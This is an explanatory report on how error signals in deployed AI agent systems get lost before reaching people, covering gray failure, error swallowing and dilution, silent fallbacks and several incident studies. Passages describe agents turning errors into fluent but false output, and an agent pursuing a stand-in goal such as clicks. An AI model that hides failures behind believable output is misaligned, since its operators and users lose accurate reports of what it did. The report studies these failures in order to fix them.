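# Why error signals fail to reach people in deployed AI agent systems

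## The path from an error to a person who can act

An AI agent system uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, often on a schedule and with nobody watching. Such systems fail for the same reasons as other software, such as when a password expires, a disk fills up, or another company's server stops responding. Often some part of the system detects the fault, but the people responsible for the system may not find out for hours or weeks.

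In a hypothetical case, an agent prepares a nightly digest for the manager of a small firm, covering new email, the next day's meetings and any overdue invoices. One night the agent's login to the invoicing service has expired, so the service rejects its request. The software logs the refusal, and the language model writes the digest from the data it has. At seven in the morning the manager receives a tidy digest that lists zero overdue invoices, and so doesn't chase any payments that day. The scheduler has marked the job as finished, and the status page is still green.

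### The parts of the system

The agent runtime is the software that schedules an agent's jobs, calls the model and its tools, stores memory and delivers output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers 22 incidents in one such system, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. The operator is the person or team responsible for keeping the system working. In Wu's case the operator was also the user, but in the invented case the manager is only the user, and somebody else looks after the software.

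A language model on its own only produces text. To query a database or read a calendar, it makes a tool call. It outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, and the runtime passes these to the program behind the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside programs, gives the example of a weather tool that takes the argument "New York" and returns a temperature.

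Software produces several kinds of record as it runs. OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for producing these records, defines three in its *Observability primer*. A log is a series of timestamped messages. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last hour. A trace is the path of a single request through all the services that handle it. Any of these can contain an error signal, which is any sign within the system that something failed, such as an exception, a log line, a status code or a monitor's flag.

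An alert is a message that the system sends to a person because an error signal met some rule. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, sorts alerts into tickets, emails and pages; a page is an alert that should interrupt someone at once. A complaint from a user is not an alert, a distinction that O'Reilly's *Reduce toil through better alerting* also makes. By convention, a log entry is not an alert either, so a developer who only logs an error has not asked anyone to act on it. Conference slides hosted by USENIX, an association for computing research and practice, sort monitoring output by the response it calls for: immediate action for a page, eventual action for a ticket, and no action for a log, which is kept for later diagnosis.

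### Six stages

A warning has to get through six stages before it does any good. The table follows the expired login through them.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the invoice warning could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Some part of the system registers the failure | The invoicing tool returns an empty list in place of an error |
| Kept intact | The cause survives each handover between programs | "Login expired" turns into "request failed" |
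| Delivered | An alert arrives where a person could see it | No rule turns the log line into an alert |
| Noticed | The person sees the alert and does not dismiss it as noise | It is the fortieth message of the night |
| Understood | The person works out what failed and what it affects | The operator cannot tell that "job 14" produces the digest |
| Acted on | Someone does something about it in time | The operator assumes that a colleague has renewed the login |

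This ordering is meant to make the explanation clearer. It is not an industry standard or a research finding, and the path could also be divided differently. In the invented case, the warning got through the first two stages and stopped at delivery.

Suppose each of the six stages passes on 90% of the warnings it receives, independently of the others. About 53% of warnings (0.9⁶) would then lead to action. Making one stage perfect would raise that only to 59% (0.9⁵). For 90% of warnings to lead to action, each stage would have to pass on about 98.3% of what it receives.

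Real stages are not independent, so the share of warnings that get through depends heavily on how much the stages' failures overlap. If all six stages fail on the same tenth of warnings, 90% get through, but if each fails on a different tenth, only 40% do. The 53% figure illustrates how losses compound and is not an estimate for any actual system.

There are at least three reasons to expect overlap. First, one fault can disable several safeguards at once. In a nine-hour outage that Wu describes, three separate alarms failed, and a single filter for quiet hours silenced both message channels, including the emergency one. Two alarm routes that each fail one time in ten would both fail one time in a hundred if they were independent, but a shared filter removes most of that benefit. Second, damage at one stage can carry into the next, since an error that arrives without information about its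 cause is harder to understand. Third, improving one stage can weaken another. Google warns that when pages come too often, employees skim or ignore them, including the real ones. If a team delivers more alerts, people may therefore notice fewer of the ones that matter.

### Missing detectors and lost signals

An operator can be unaware of an error because nobody wrote a check for that kind of fault, so nothing in the system registered it. In other cases, an error signal existed but was lost before it reached the operator. These cases look the same to the operator and are easy to confuse, but they need different repairs.

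Adding a missing detector requires imagining a fault that has not happened yet. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the system's own audit could have caught them beforehand. In 12, the audit had no check of the relevant kind, so running the existing checks more diligently would not have helped. The incidents all came from one system, and its operators classified them. Fixing a lost signal takes less foresight, because the information is already in the system and the work is to find where it stops. Lost signals are the main subject here, though one incident can involve both problems, as when an audit lacks a check for a fault that another program has logged.

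A failure is silent if the automated indicators stay green or no actionable warning reaches a person. The second condition matters because some silent failures produce many alerts. Wu's main criterion was that all indicators stayed green, but the study also included borderline incidents in which an alert arrived with nothing in it that a person could use.

A warning is actionable if it reaches someone who can act and makes clear what failed, what that affects, and what to do or decide next. A team can test a warning by showing the intended recipient only the message and asking them for those three things. The next step can be an investigation if the message specifies where to begin. If the recipient can only guess, the warning fails the test. It also fails if the recipient understands it but has neither the access nor the authority to act.

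The message "Job 14 exited with code 1" is inadequate because it leaves out what the failure affected and how to fix it. A better message is "The invoice section of this morning's digest is wrong because the login to the invoicing service expired at 02:10. Renew the login and rerun the job." This works if it goes to someone who has the password. If it goes to the manager, the last sentence should instead tell her to ignore the zero in the invoice section and check the invoices herself.

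PagerDuty's *Definitions*, from a company that sells alerting software, applies "actionable" to incidents instead of messages. An incident is actionable when a responder has a clear action to take, and is otherwise an informational false alarm. This distinction is useful but not enough, because a fault with an obvious remedy can still produce a message that hides the remedy.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes part of this problem, drawing on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Designers of fault-tolerant systems commonly assume that a component either works or stops. In a gray failure, a component keeps running but works badly. For example, a network switch drops a few packets at random, or a disk slows down, and the mechanism that replaces dead components does not react.

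Huang and colleagues define gray failure using four roles. A *system* provides a service, and an *app* uses it; the app may be a program, a user or an operator. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about the system's health, and a *reactor* uses that information to start repairs. A system is in gray failure when it appears unhealthy to at least one app but healthy to the observer. They call this mismatch differential observability. Because the app and the observer can each judge the system healthy or unhealthy, there are four possible cases.

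| | App finds the system healthy | App finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds it healthy | No failure, or a minor latent one | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts |
| Observer finds it unhealthy | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, such as a crash: repair starts |

A failure detector that relies on heartbeats, regular signals whose absence raises an alarm, can report that a system is healthy when no customer can use it. This happens if the module that answers requests hangs while the module that sends heartbeats keeps running. Something similar happened on Azure when virtual machines lost their network connections, for instance because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats still reached the failure detector because they didn't use those connections, but went through a program on the host computer that communicated with each virtual machine locally.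 Recovery therefore didn't begin until a user reported the problem.

That incident falls between a missing detector and a lost signal. Counters inside one affected machine showed network traffic dropping shortly after the event that triggered the failure, but nobody had connected those counters to the detector.

Gray failures also tend to move through the table over time. A memory leak begins as a latent fault that the system absorbs, becomes a gray failure once some users feel it, and ends as an outage that the observer detects. A warning that someone can act on is most valuable in the middle stage, when users are already affected but a full outage is still avoidable. Huang and colleagues write that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience at one provider and give no count. *Gray Failure*, a 2024 conference talk by Li and Huang, makes much the same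 claim, again from experience at Azure.

### What changes with a language model

The digest does not fit the table well. Here the runtime is the system, the scheduler's check for finished jobs is the observer, and the manager is the app. The scheduler registers a success, and the manager notices nothing wrong because the digest's zero looks the same whether or not the agent reached the invoicing service. The case therefore belongs in the top-left cell. Huang and colleagues allow for latent faults there, but they mean small ones that the system suppresses, and a false statement about a firm's unpaid invoices is not small.

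In a gray failure, the system's own monitoring misses the problem and users have to notice it, as happened on Azure. A system that writes fluent text can hide the problem from users too. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behavior, in which the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and believable but false.

Software could report success while returning the wrong output long before language models existed. Google counts a web response with a success code and the wrong content as an error, and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the cart. A shopper can see that the shoes are missing, but the manager would have to open the invoicing service and compare it with the digest, which was meant to spare her that work.

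Language models also change where an error goes first. In an agent system, it often goes to the model, by design. The Model Context Protocol divides errors into two groups. Protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, go to the client (the program that connects the model to its tools), which may pass them to the model. Tool execution errors, such as a failed outside service or a date out of range, come back as a tool result flagged as a failure. The client should give these errors, which the specification describes as containing "actionable feedback", to the model so that it can correct itself. The standard involves people mainly before the call, when applications should let a person refuse it.

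Sending an error to the model makes sense when the model caused it. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal by a contributor to the standard, recommends telling the model why a tool rejected its arguments. Its example is a flight-booking tool that refuses dates in the past. When the error stopped at the client, the model retried without knowing what was wrong, and the proposal describes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically repeating the same wrong request three times. Given the reason and today's date, a model can fix the request "without human intervention". The proposal claims a significant gain in completed tasks but provides no measurements. Its reasoning holds without them, since nobody wants to be paged about a mistyped date.

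The model cannot renew an expired login, yet that error may well take the same route. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide for developers who write tools in Python, tells them to raise a tool error when, for example, an outside service times out. The request then counts as successful. The model receives the error message, and the server logs a single line at the level INFO, which is for routine events, so a log that keeps only warnings and more severe events omits it. The guide presents this as an advantage because unexpected crashes, which are logged at the level ERROR with full details, then stand out. Its rule of thumb is to raise a tool error if a smarter model could have avoided the failure. A smarter model could not prevent an outside service from timing out, but the guide still lists timeouts among tool errors, presumably because the model can try again.

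The equivalent guide for TypeScript, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, advises developers to "pick by audience". It lists the model and the host application as audiences, but not operators.

An alert is still possible. Every failed result still carries the flag, so a runtime could count the flags and page somebody when the invoicing tool fails two nights running. Until somebody builds that, the error may reach a person only through what the model writes, and the manager hears about the expired login only if the digest mentions it. Some developers now test how well agents report such failures. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes an evaluator in which a language model grades, on five levels, how clearly and openly an agent tells the user that a tool or service has failed. Even if the agent reports the failure clearly, the invoicing login stays expired unless the manager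 tells the operator.

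## What incident reports show about silent failures

The evidence on silent failures comes only from those that someone eventually noticed. Wu's record is the most detailed, but it covers a single system. Other studies cover more systems but give less detail about who noticed each failure and when. Their headline percentages cannot be compared directly because each is a share of something different.

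### Wu's 22 incidents

Wu's assistant began running in March 2026 on one computer and used models from eight providers. One person operated it, with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as an engineering collaborator. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automated tests of individual pieces of code. A daily audit also ran 827 governance checks, which compared the system with its operators' written rules. All of these tests and checks kept passing through most of the incidents.

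The 22 incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026, and each has a postmortem that traces its chain of causes. Wu also counts at least 28 times when an error signal failed to reach a person in a form they could act on, since a single incident can involve several such failures. The incidents fall into five classes.

| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment and platform quirks | 1 | Code that works during development behaves differently on the machine that runs it |
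| B. Design-assumption mismatches | 4 | Two parts of the system disagree, for instance about a format, and the tests share the mistaken assumption |
| C. Error swallowing and dilution | 5 | Code hides an error, or passes it on without its cause |
| D. Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | The system turns an error into believable false output |
| E. Operational omission and forensic blind spots | 8 | Nobody carried out a necessary step, or a diagnostic tool gave a false reading |

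These counts depend on which failure in the chain determines an incident's class. Fabrication typically begins with a class A, B or C failure that leaves an error message where a model expects data. One class E incident involved a watchdog (a program that checks whether other programs are running) that a class A quirk had stopped and that stayed down for a week. Classifying that incident by its first cause would double the class A count. In one of the four class D incidents, the model call had failed and an ordinary fallback script produced the false output, although Wu describes the class as unique to systems with language models.

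### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu found that nearly every incident had three kinds of cause. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever hides it. In the invoice example, the trigger is the expired login. The amplifier is the step that gives the model incomplete data as if it were complete. The concealer is the scheduler's rule that any job that produces a digest counts as successful.

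Somebody still has to renew the login, but a team that does only that will have the same trouble when the invoicing service times out or changes its data format. New triggers will keep appearing, but the amplifiers and concealers are part of the system's design and limited in number. Wu reports that every recurrence followed a repair that addressed only the trigger. The most productive repairs went further. One replaced 20 copies of a faulty piece of code with a single shared routine.

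The two operators who made the repairs also drew these distinctions afterward, so the pattern is an interpretation rather than a test result. The amplifier and concealer categories can also overlap. A tool that returns an empty list when its login fails both spreads the fault and hides it. The scheme is still useful in a postmortem because teams that use it look for a second and third repair after the obvious one.

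### How long the silences lasted

According to Wu, the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Faults in the code tended to surface quickly because a test or the next run exposed them. The faults that lasted longest were in places where no test ran, such as the operating system's permissions or mismatches between the jobs the system was supposed to run and the jobs someone had scheduled.

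Both ends of that range are uncertain. The nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed is in the same set of incidents, but it is shorter than the stated minimum. The 60-day case was a backup that failed because the operating system denied it permission. The operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so for much of that time they knew that the backup was failing but not why. Wu elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation. If a silence ends when a person learns of the failure, this one appears to have lasted much less than 60 days. Wu's estimate that detecting silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them is also weaker as a result, because it may count time spent on diagnosis as silence.

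The record can also err in the other direction, by understating how long failures stay silent. It contains only failures that had stopped being silent by the end of the study, so the longest silences are the most likely to be missing. If failures began at a steady rate over the roughly 90 days that the system had been running, the record would include about 99% of one-day silences but only a third of 60-day silences, because a 60-day silence had to begin in the first 30 days to end in time. It could not include a 100-day silence at all.

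Wu calls the durations "right-censored", a statistical term for cases known to have lasted at least a certain time. The problem here is slightly worse because nobody knows how many unfinished cases there are, which a researcher with censored data would know.

### Who noticed

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output as a user would. Some of this reading happened in a weekly 30-minute session in which the operator looked at the product and was not allowed to write code. The 70% figure, which would be about 15 of 22 incidents, is rough. Wu labels the shares as qualitative and gives two other means of discovery only as "high" and "rising".

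Tests score close to zero in the same comparison, but as Wu acknowledges, the selection of cases guarantees this. A fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident, so the record would look the same however many other faults the tests stopped in those eight weeks. The study therefore shows that a person can find failures that a large set of passing checks has missed, but not that people detect more faults than tests do.

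Wu adds that this operator may have been unusually attentive. Reading the output also catches only errors that are noticeable there, and the digest's false zero did not look like an error.

No independent annotator checked the operators' classification of their own incidents. Wu estimates that reasonable observers could disagree about whether two or three of the 22 count as silent. The paper is a preprint, released before peer review, and Claude helped write both it and the postmortems. Claude's involvement matters more than usual because the paper is about how models turn scraps of evidence into convincing accounts. The postmortems and code are public, so outsiders can check the dates and counts, though checking the causal explanations takes more work. Wu expects the mechanisms to appear in other systems but doesn't claim that the frequencies will be similar, which seems the right way to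 read the study.

### Incidents from the public record

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 50 incidents from many systems, 36 of them from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems and press reports. It counts a failure as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. By that definition, 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) were silent.

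The other 14 incidents are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns at companies. She leaves them out of the 53% figure, but argues that they confirm it because including them gives 52%. Composites cannot confirm how often real incidents occur, because the author constructed them.

The 36 public incidents are a mixed group. Bajaj's sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office accounting software that dates from 1999 and led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Serious harm is also more likely to enter the public record, and Bajaj rates 81% of these incidents as critical or high in severity. The 53% figure could be too high or too low as a result, since courts and regulators rarely hear about harmless silent failures or brief, obvious outages. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 37% to 68%.

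The share of failures that were silent varied considerably across Bajaj's six classes. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, compared with eight of the thirteen safety and compliance failures. The abstract describes the Operational class, which covers process failures such as missing alerts or instructions, as wholly silent. The body of the paper instead says this of the Evaluation class, in which the measuring system itself is at fault. The data support the body, since all five real Evaluation incidents were silent, while the Operational class contains no real incidents and Bajaj gives its usual detectability as "delayed".

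The abstract therefore seems to contain a mistake. The 100% figure is not very informative, because she defines Evaluation failures as silent. Excluding those five incidents, 14 of the remaining 31 (45%) were silent.

Bajaj labeled the incidents herself. A second annotator, Meta engineer Mukund Pandey, checked 20 of them and agreed with her every time, but the check covered only each incident's class, not whether it was silent. Bajaj also cites a paper by Pandey, and she discloses the connection.

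The 53% figure depends on the untested label, which she does not apply consistently. One of her opening examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York lawyer filed a brief with six citations invented by ChatGPT. She writes that no alert fired, but her data sample lists the case as "delayed", with discovery after 48 hours. Relabeling it as silent would raise the silent share to 56%. Her reference list also attaches the identifier of Wu's preprint to a different title by four other people, so its entries need checking.

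### Structural and incidental blindness

Bajaj's definitions are more useful than her percentage. She calls a failing system evaluation-blind when every measurement its team has deployed looks normal. In her notation, M is the set of deployed measurements and s is the state of the system. A failing system is evaluation-blind when δ(s, M) = 0, where δ(s, M) is 1 if at least one measurement in M falls outside its normal range and 0 otherwise.

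She then considers a larger set, M*, of every measurement the team could build from the signals the system already produces. If δ(s, M*) = 1, the blindness is incidental, because the information exists and the team has not used it. If δ(s, M*) = 0, the blindness is structural, and more monitoring of the existing signals will not help.

Both kinds of blindness can occur in the invoice example. If the runtime logs the refused login, the blindness is incidental, and a rule that watches for that log line would fix it. If the tool returns an empty list both when the login has expired and when no invoices are overdue, and nothing else records the difference, the blindness is structural, and someone has to change the tool. The distinction between incidental and structural blindness differs slightly from the one between lost signals and missing detectors, because incidental blindness includes both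 a warning that was lost and a check that nobody wrote but easily could have.

In three of the six classes, Bajaj judges most of her deployment failures to be incidental, which is encouraging if true. But the boundary between incidental and structural blindness is hard to draw. Her example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used library for training language models that corrupted the training calculation while the usual progress measures looked normal. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification. Yet she also says that auditing one of the calculation's intermediate values could detect the bug. If a team could have run that audit on data it already had, the blindness was incidental by her definition.

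### Pandey's seven failure modes

Pandey's paper is about agents specifically. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes seven ways in which they fail in production:

- An early mistake passes through later steps, each of which builds on it.
- A tool returns old or partial data when it should report a failure.
- The outputs narrow to a few repetitive patterns.
- The same request gets different answers through different channels.
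- A correct decision comes with a wrong explanation.
- The system takes shortcuts under heavy load.
- The system pursues a stand-in for its real goal, such as clicks.

The second of these resembles the expired login. In Pandey's example, a service that supplied user profiles began timing out, and the software filled the gaps with stored or default values. The system then wrongly approved some requests, while its logs showed no failures. According to Pandey, some of the other problems took days or weeks to find, with several days for a chain of mistakes, one to two weeks for the narrowing outputs, and several weeks for the mistaken goal.

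Pandey concludes that standard metrics miss four of the seven failures entirely and catch the other three only partly or late. The evidence is thin, because the accounts from production come without data and the four experiments use synthetic records. In one experiment, Pandey simulated five weeks of outputs that became less varied, held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88, and then reported flat accuracy as the key result. This illustrates such a failure but cannot show that accuracy misses it in practice. Pandey also writes in the limitations section that all the experiments used public benchmark datasets, which contradicts the paper's own description of them.

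Bajaj cites the flat accuracy as empirical data. Pandey also checked her labels, so the two papers should not count as independent support for each other.

### A service whose failures produce error codes

A contrasting study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), covers incidents at Microsoft's inference service, which runs AI models and returns their answers to customers' software. (Kai Wu of Microsoft is not the Wu who wrote the study of 22 incidents.) It includes all 156 incidents between April and June 2025 that had a severity of 2 or 2.5, on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4 (least critical).

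Automatic alerts caught 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. This looks much better than Wu's record, as one would expect, because about 60% of the incidents began with faults that interrupt the service. These faults were in the software that runs the models, and were most often timeouts or exhausted resources.

An explicit error code does not guarantee a timely alert. Ranganathan and colleagues list an HTTP error code (the standard number a web service returns when a request fails) for every incident, so some part of the system had registered an error each time. Automatic alerts still failed to come first in 41 incidents, about a quarter of the total. The researchers mention services with little traffic and overly permissive alert thresholds among the monitoring gaps that delayed detection.

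The 74% is not a detection rate for AI failures in general, because the study leaves out less severe incidents and the incident system would have no entry for a fault that nobody noticed. The study also has little data on believable false answers, which normally arrive with a success code. The nearest category, invalid output caused by a configuration error, has about five incidents.

The study's labeling was more careful than Wu's or Bajaj's. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause, and a second round of labeling on 31 of them gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That check also covered causes and not detection, but detection depends less on judgment because it is a matter of whether an alert fired before the first complaint.

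### Evidence from coding agents

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) draws on bug reports from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, CrewAI and LangChain. Silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 reports, compared with 71 for crashes.

In Gemini CLI, 33 of 90 reports concerned silent errors and 23 concerned crashes, while in LangChain, 5 of 47 concerned silent errors and 37 concerned crashes. This may be because LangChain is a toolkit that passes its exceptions to a developer's program, which then stops, whereas Gemini CLI is a finished product designed to keep the session going. The study covers only bugs that users noticed, and noticing them can take work. To spot one of the silent failures, a user had to check the agent's account of its actions against its configuration and its log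 of tool calls.

Bug reports and incident reports don't show how many runs went well, but a laboratory study can. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable runs. In 170 of those runs (16.5%), the agent's code passed the available functional checks but contained a confirmed security flaw. Some of the frameworks assign a second agent to review the code, but in the confirmed cases those reviewers did not stop the flaw.

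This rate does not apply to lost warnings. The functional checks did not test for security flaws, so they produced no errors, which makes these cases missing detectors in the terms used earlier. All seven frameworks also ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

### What a report needs to record

To measure silent failures, we need four facts about each incident: when the failure started, when the first error signal appeared, when a person first noticed, and who that person was. A report on the invoice digest might look like this.

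| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start | Tuesday, 02:10: the login expires |
| First signal | Tuesday, 02:30: the runtime logs the refused request |
| First human notice | Friday of the following week, 10:00 |
| Who noticed, and how | The firm's bookkeeper, while looking through the invoicing service |

The silence lasted a little over ten days. Its length is the sum of two intervals:

silence span = (first signal − start) + (first human notice − first signal)

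The signal took 20 minutes to appear and more than ten days to reach a person. A faster detector could have saved this firm at most 20 minutes, so the team should work on getting the signal to a person. If the two intervals were reversed, better alert routing would have saved at most 20 minutes. The formula does not apply when a person notices the failure before any signal appears, and the report should then state that no signal came first.

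*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a case in which nearly all the delay falls in the first interval. At step 2 of a task, an agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without any output, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. The first error message appeared at step 23. The study counts the invisible period as 17 steps, starting from step 6, when the agent had fully committed to the wrong folder. The period is 21 steps if counted from the original error, so a report should state which starting point it uses. The message at step 23 went to the agent, so a person may have learned of the problem even later.

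Each incident report should record who noticed the failure and how. Others could then check Wu's 70% figure by counting incidents. The 60-day backup failure suggests that reports should also record when someone understood the cause, so that readers don't mistake time spent on diagnosis for time when the failure went unnoticed.

Existing proposals do not quite cover this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators, with a focus on causes. In one example, which resembles the digest, a customer-support agent sometimes cannot reach a customer's order history and gives generic advice instead. The paper's recommendations include identifying the exact versions of the model and tools in reports, and retaining timestamped logs and details of tool errors. An investigator could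 often use these to identify the start of the failure and the first signal, but the recommendations do not include recording who noticed the failure or when.

Ezell and colleagues' approach to storing logs also works less well when a failure goes unnoticed for a long time. They note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and they recommend a similar practice, with longer storage if an investigation becomes necessary. But an investigation cannot begin until someone notices the failure, and if that takes 60 days, a 30-day log will no longer contain the beginning. They do suggest keeping logs longer from the outset where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, which would help in those settings.

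*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists what information incident reports require as an open problem. A team can record these four facts without waiting for a standard. It needs to record them both for failures that an alert caught within minutes and for those that stayed hidden for weeks, so that it can calculate what share of its known failures the alerts catch.

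## How software loses an error or its cause

When a program cannot do what another program asked, it usually signals this with an error code or an exception. The code that responds, called an error handler, can try again, use a substitute, stop the program or pass the error on. Many error signals are lost in error handlers, often because of a choice that seemed sensible to the developer at the time.

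### Error handlers and their tests

The problem is older than language models. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. It classes 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92% of these, the software explicitly signaled an error that need not have been fatal, and its error-handling code then dealt with it wrongly. The same happened in only 25% of the other failures, and so in roughly 40% of the whole sample.

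In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error. Yuan and colleagues count a handler as ignoring the error if it only writes to the log, as nearly all of these did. In one case, the database HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large when the file system malfunctioned. HBase had already removed its record of the old table, and the handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by adding a line that retried the split.

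Another 8% of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that overreacted and shut down a whole cluster of machines because of a minor error.

In all but one case, the developers had checked for the error but then wrote a careless response to it. The study's figures do not measure silent failures. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 45 were crashes, hangs, or actual or potential data loss, and only one appeared to users as an incorrect result. The study sampled only failures, so it does not show how many handlers worked.

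Yuan and colleagues judge that any test that ran every line of the error handlers would have exposed 23% of the catastrophic failures. Coding agents also seem to leave much of this code untested. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 code changes submitted by five coding agents. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested part, with tests missing up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. Untested handlers may be correct, but their first real run may be during a failure.

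### Swallowing

Error swallowing means that code catches or ignores an error and then reports nothing, or reports success. Wu's daily audit did this with its own results. A check could pass, fail, or crash before reaching an answer, in which case the audit gave it the status "error". The summary then worked roughly as follows. (All the pseudocode in this section simplifies the published descriptions.)

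```
failed = number of results with status "fail"
if failed == 0:
    print("all invariants hold")
```

Suppose a program checks 827 invariants, which are rules that should always be true of the system. 800 checks pass and 27 crash. No result has the status "fail", so the summary prints that every invariant holds, although nobody knows whether those 27 do. It would print the same message if all 827 checks crashed.

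The repair is to treat "unknown" as a result of its own:

```
if failed > 0:               result = "FAILED"
else if passed < expected:   result = "UNKNOWN"
else:                        result = "PASSED"
```

The expected number has to come from a source outside the run, such as a list of all the checks, so that a check that never started also counts as unknown. Even this would have missed a later fault in Wu's audit. For months, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code because the audit read their instructions from the wrong field, and each one counted as a pass.

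Tools need the same third state. The Model Context Protocol lets a developer declare the format of a tool's results and recommends that the client check each result against it. But an empty list is valid, so if the digest's invoicing tool returned one because its login had expired, the result could still pass the check. The developer would have to make the tool return an error instead, or add a required field that records whether the tool completed the lookup.

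Agent frameworks can also return wrong results without raising any error. In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI with valid but unusual inputs, each paired with an expected result. When a result was unexpected, an AI agent read the documentation and code to decide whether it was a bug. This turned up 40 previously unknown bugs, 30 of which the frameworks' developers confirmed. Long and colleagues explain that bugs in these frameworks appear either as ordinary exceptions or as silent errors, where the code finishes running but gives a wrong result. A silent bug may not involve a swallowed error, but it too leaves a developer's error handlers with nothing to catch.

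### Dilution

In error dilution, software passes the error on, but each layer removes some of the information about its cause. Wu's assistant was meant to send a digest every evening, but two days in a row it failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a standard code meaning that one server received an invalid response from another.

The actual cause was an exhausted quota. The primary model provider was unavailable because its circuit breaker, code that temporarily stops calls to a service after repeated failures, had opened. The request went to a fallback provider, but daytime jobs had already used up that provider's free allowance. The fallback provider stated this in the body of its response, the text that accompanies the status code. Three programs then handled the error.

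| Program | What it had | What it passed on | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, which sends requests to providers | The provider's full response, including the exhausted quota | A 502 error with the explanation in its body | The provider's error as the main message |
| Proxy, which sits between the adapter and the client | The 502 error and its body | A short text version of the error | The body, which it never read |
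| Client, which had made the request | The short text version | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" | Whatever else was left |

In pseudocode:

```
adapter:  on error e from provider:  return error(502, body = e.body)
proxy:    on error e from adapter:   return error(text(e))
client:   on error e from proxy:     alert("HTTP " + e.code + ": " + e.reason)
```

Each of the three lines is reasonable by itself. The proxy's line is an easy mistake to make in Python, where converting a web error to text typically gives only the status code and a standard phrase, and the program has to read the response body separately. Together, the lines turned a message about a quota into one that suggests a broken server. An operator who sees a 502 may well wait for it to pass, but this one came back the next day. The useful responses were to move the daytime jobs, buy more quota or find out what was wrong with the primary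 provider.

Wu's team responded with a rule that errors must keep their original cause across layers. Each program can add what it was doing, as long as it attaches the error it received:

```
on error e:
    raise error("could not write the evening digest", cause = e)
```

The operator can then trace the failed digest through the chain to the exhausted quota. Software should not show the whole chain everywhere, though, because a provider's raw response may contain account details or a customer's data. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Wu's system builds on, describes a compromise in its *Model failover* documentation. The message to the user includes the provider's status code but not the raw response, and the logs contain a structured record of each attempt.

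OpenClaw now logs which model failed, why, which one it tried next and how the sequence ended. This log matters because even a fully preserved error would have explained only half of the 502 incident. The provider's message covered the quota, but the open circuit breaker was a separate, earlier event and would not have appeared in the error chain. With the log, an operator can reconstruct the first failure even when the last fallback has failed too.

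Passing on more errors also has risks. Wu describes a helper program that retried failed commands and then, as a repair for a silent failure, returned the final error code to the script that had called it. Twenty scripts had a common setting that stops a script at the first error, so they began quitting halfway through without any alert, which was worse than the original failure.

### Silent fallback

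A fallback is what a program does when its normal method fails. One of Wu's components needed a registry file, and its developers had programmed it to check three locations. None of them contained the file on the machine that ran the assistant.

```
for each path in [path_1, path_2, path_3]:
    if a file exists at path:
        return filter built from that file
log("registry not found, running unfiltered")
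return no filter
```

The component ran without its filter for five days. A related feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The unit tests passed because their test files were laid out on the same mistaken assumption about the registry's location.

The component logged the fallback, but nobody read that line, which is unsurprising given how much software logs. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures they studied, using as little activity as possible, the median failure still produced 824 log messages.

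In a second incident, a fallback hid a programming mistake. An automated tool added validation code to eight of Wu's job scripts but left out an import, the line that makes a needed library available. The added code crashed in all eight scripts. Each crash happened inside a guard that fails open, which means the system skips a broken check and carries on.

```
try:
    setting = read_setting()      # crashes: the import is missing
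    validate(output, setting)
on any error:
    continue without validating
```

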